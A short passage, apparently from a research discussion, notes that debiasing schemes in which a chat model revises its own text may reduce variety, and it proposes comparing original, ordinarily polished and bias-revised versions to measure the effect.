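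Some debiasing programs, including Raheem's Constitutional scheme, also have a chat model revise its own text. They could reduce variety in the same way, but the rewriting study can't show how much of any loss would come from removing bias. Measuring that would require three versions of each text: the original, one that a chat model had polished in the ordinary way, and one that the same model had revised to remove bias.
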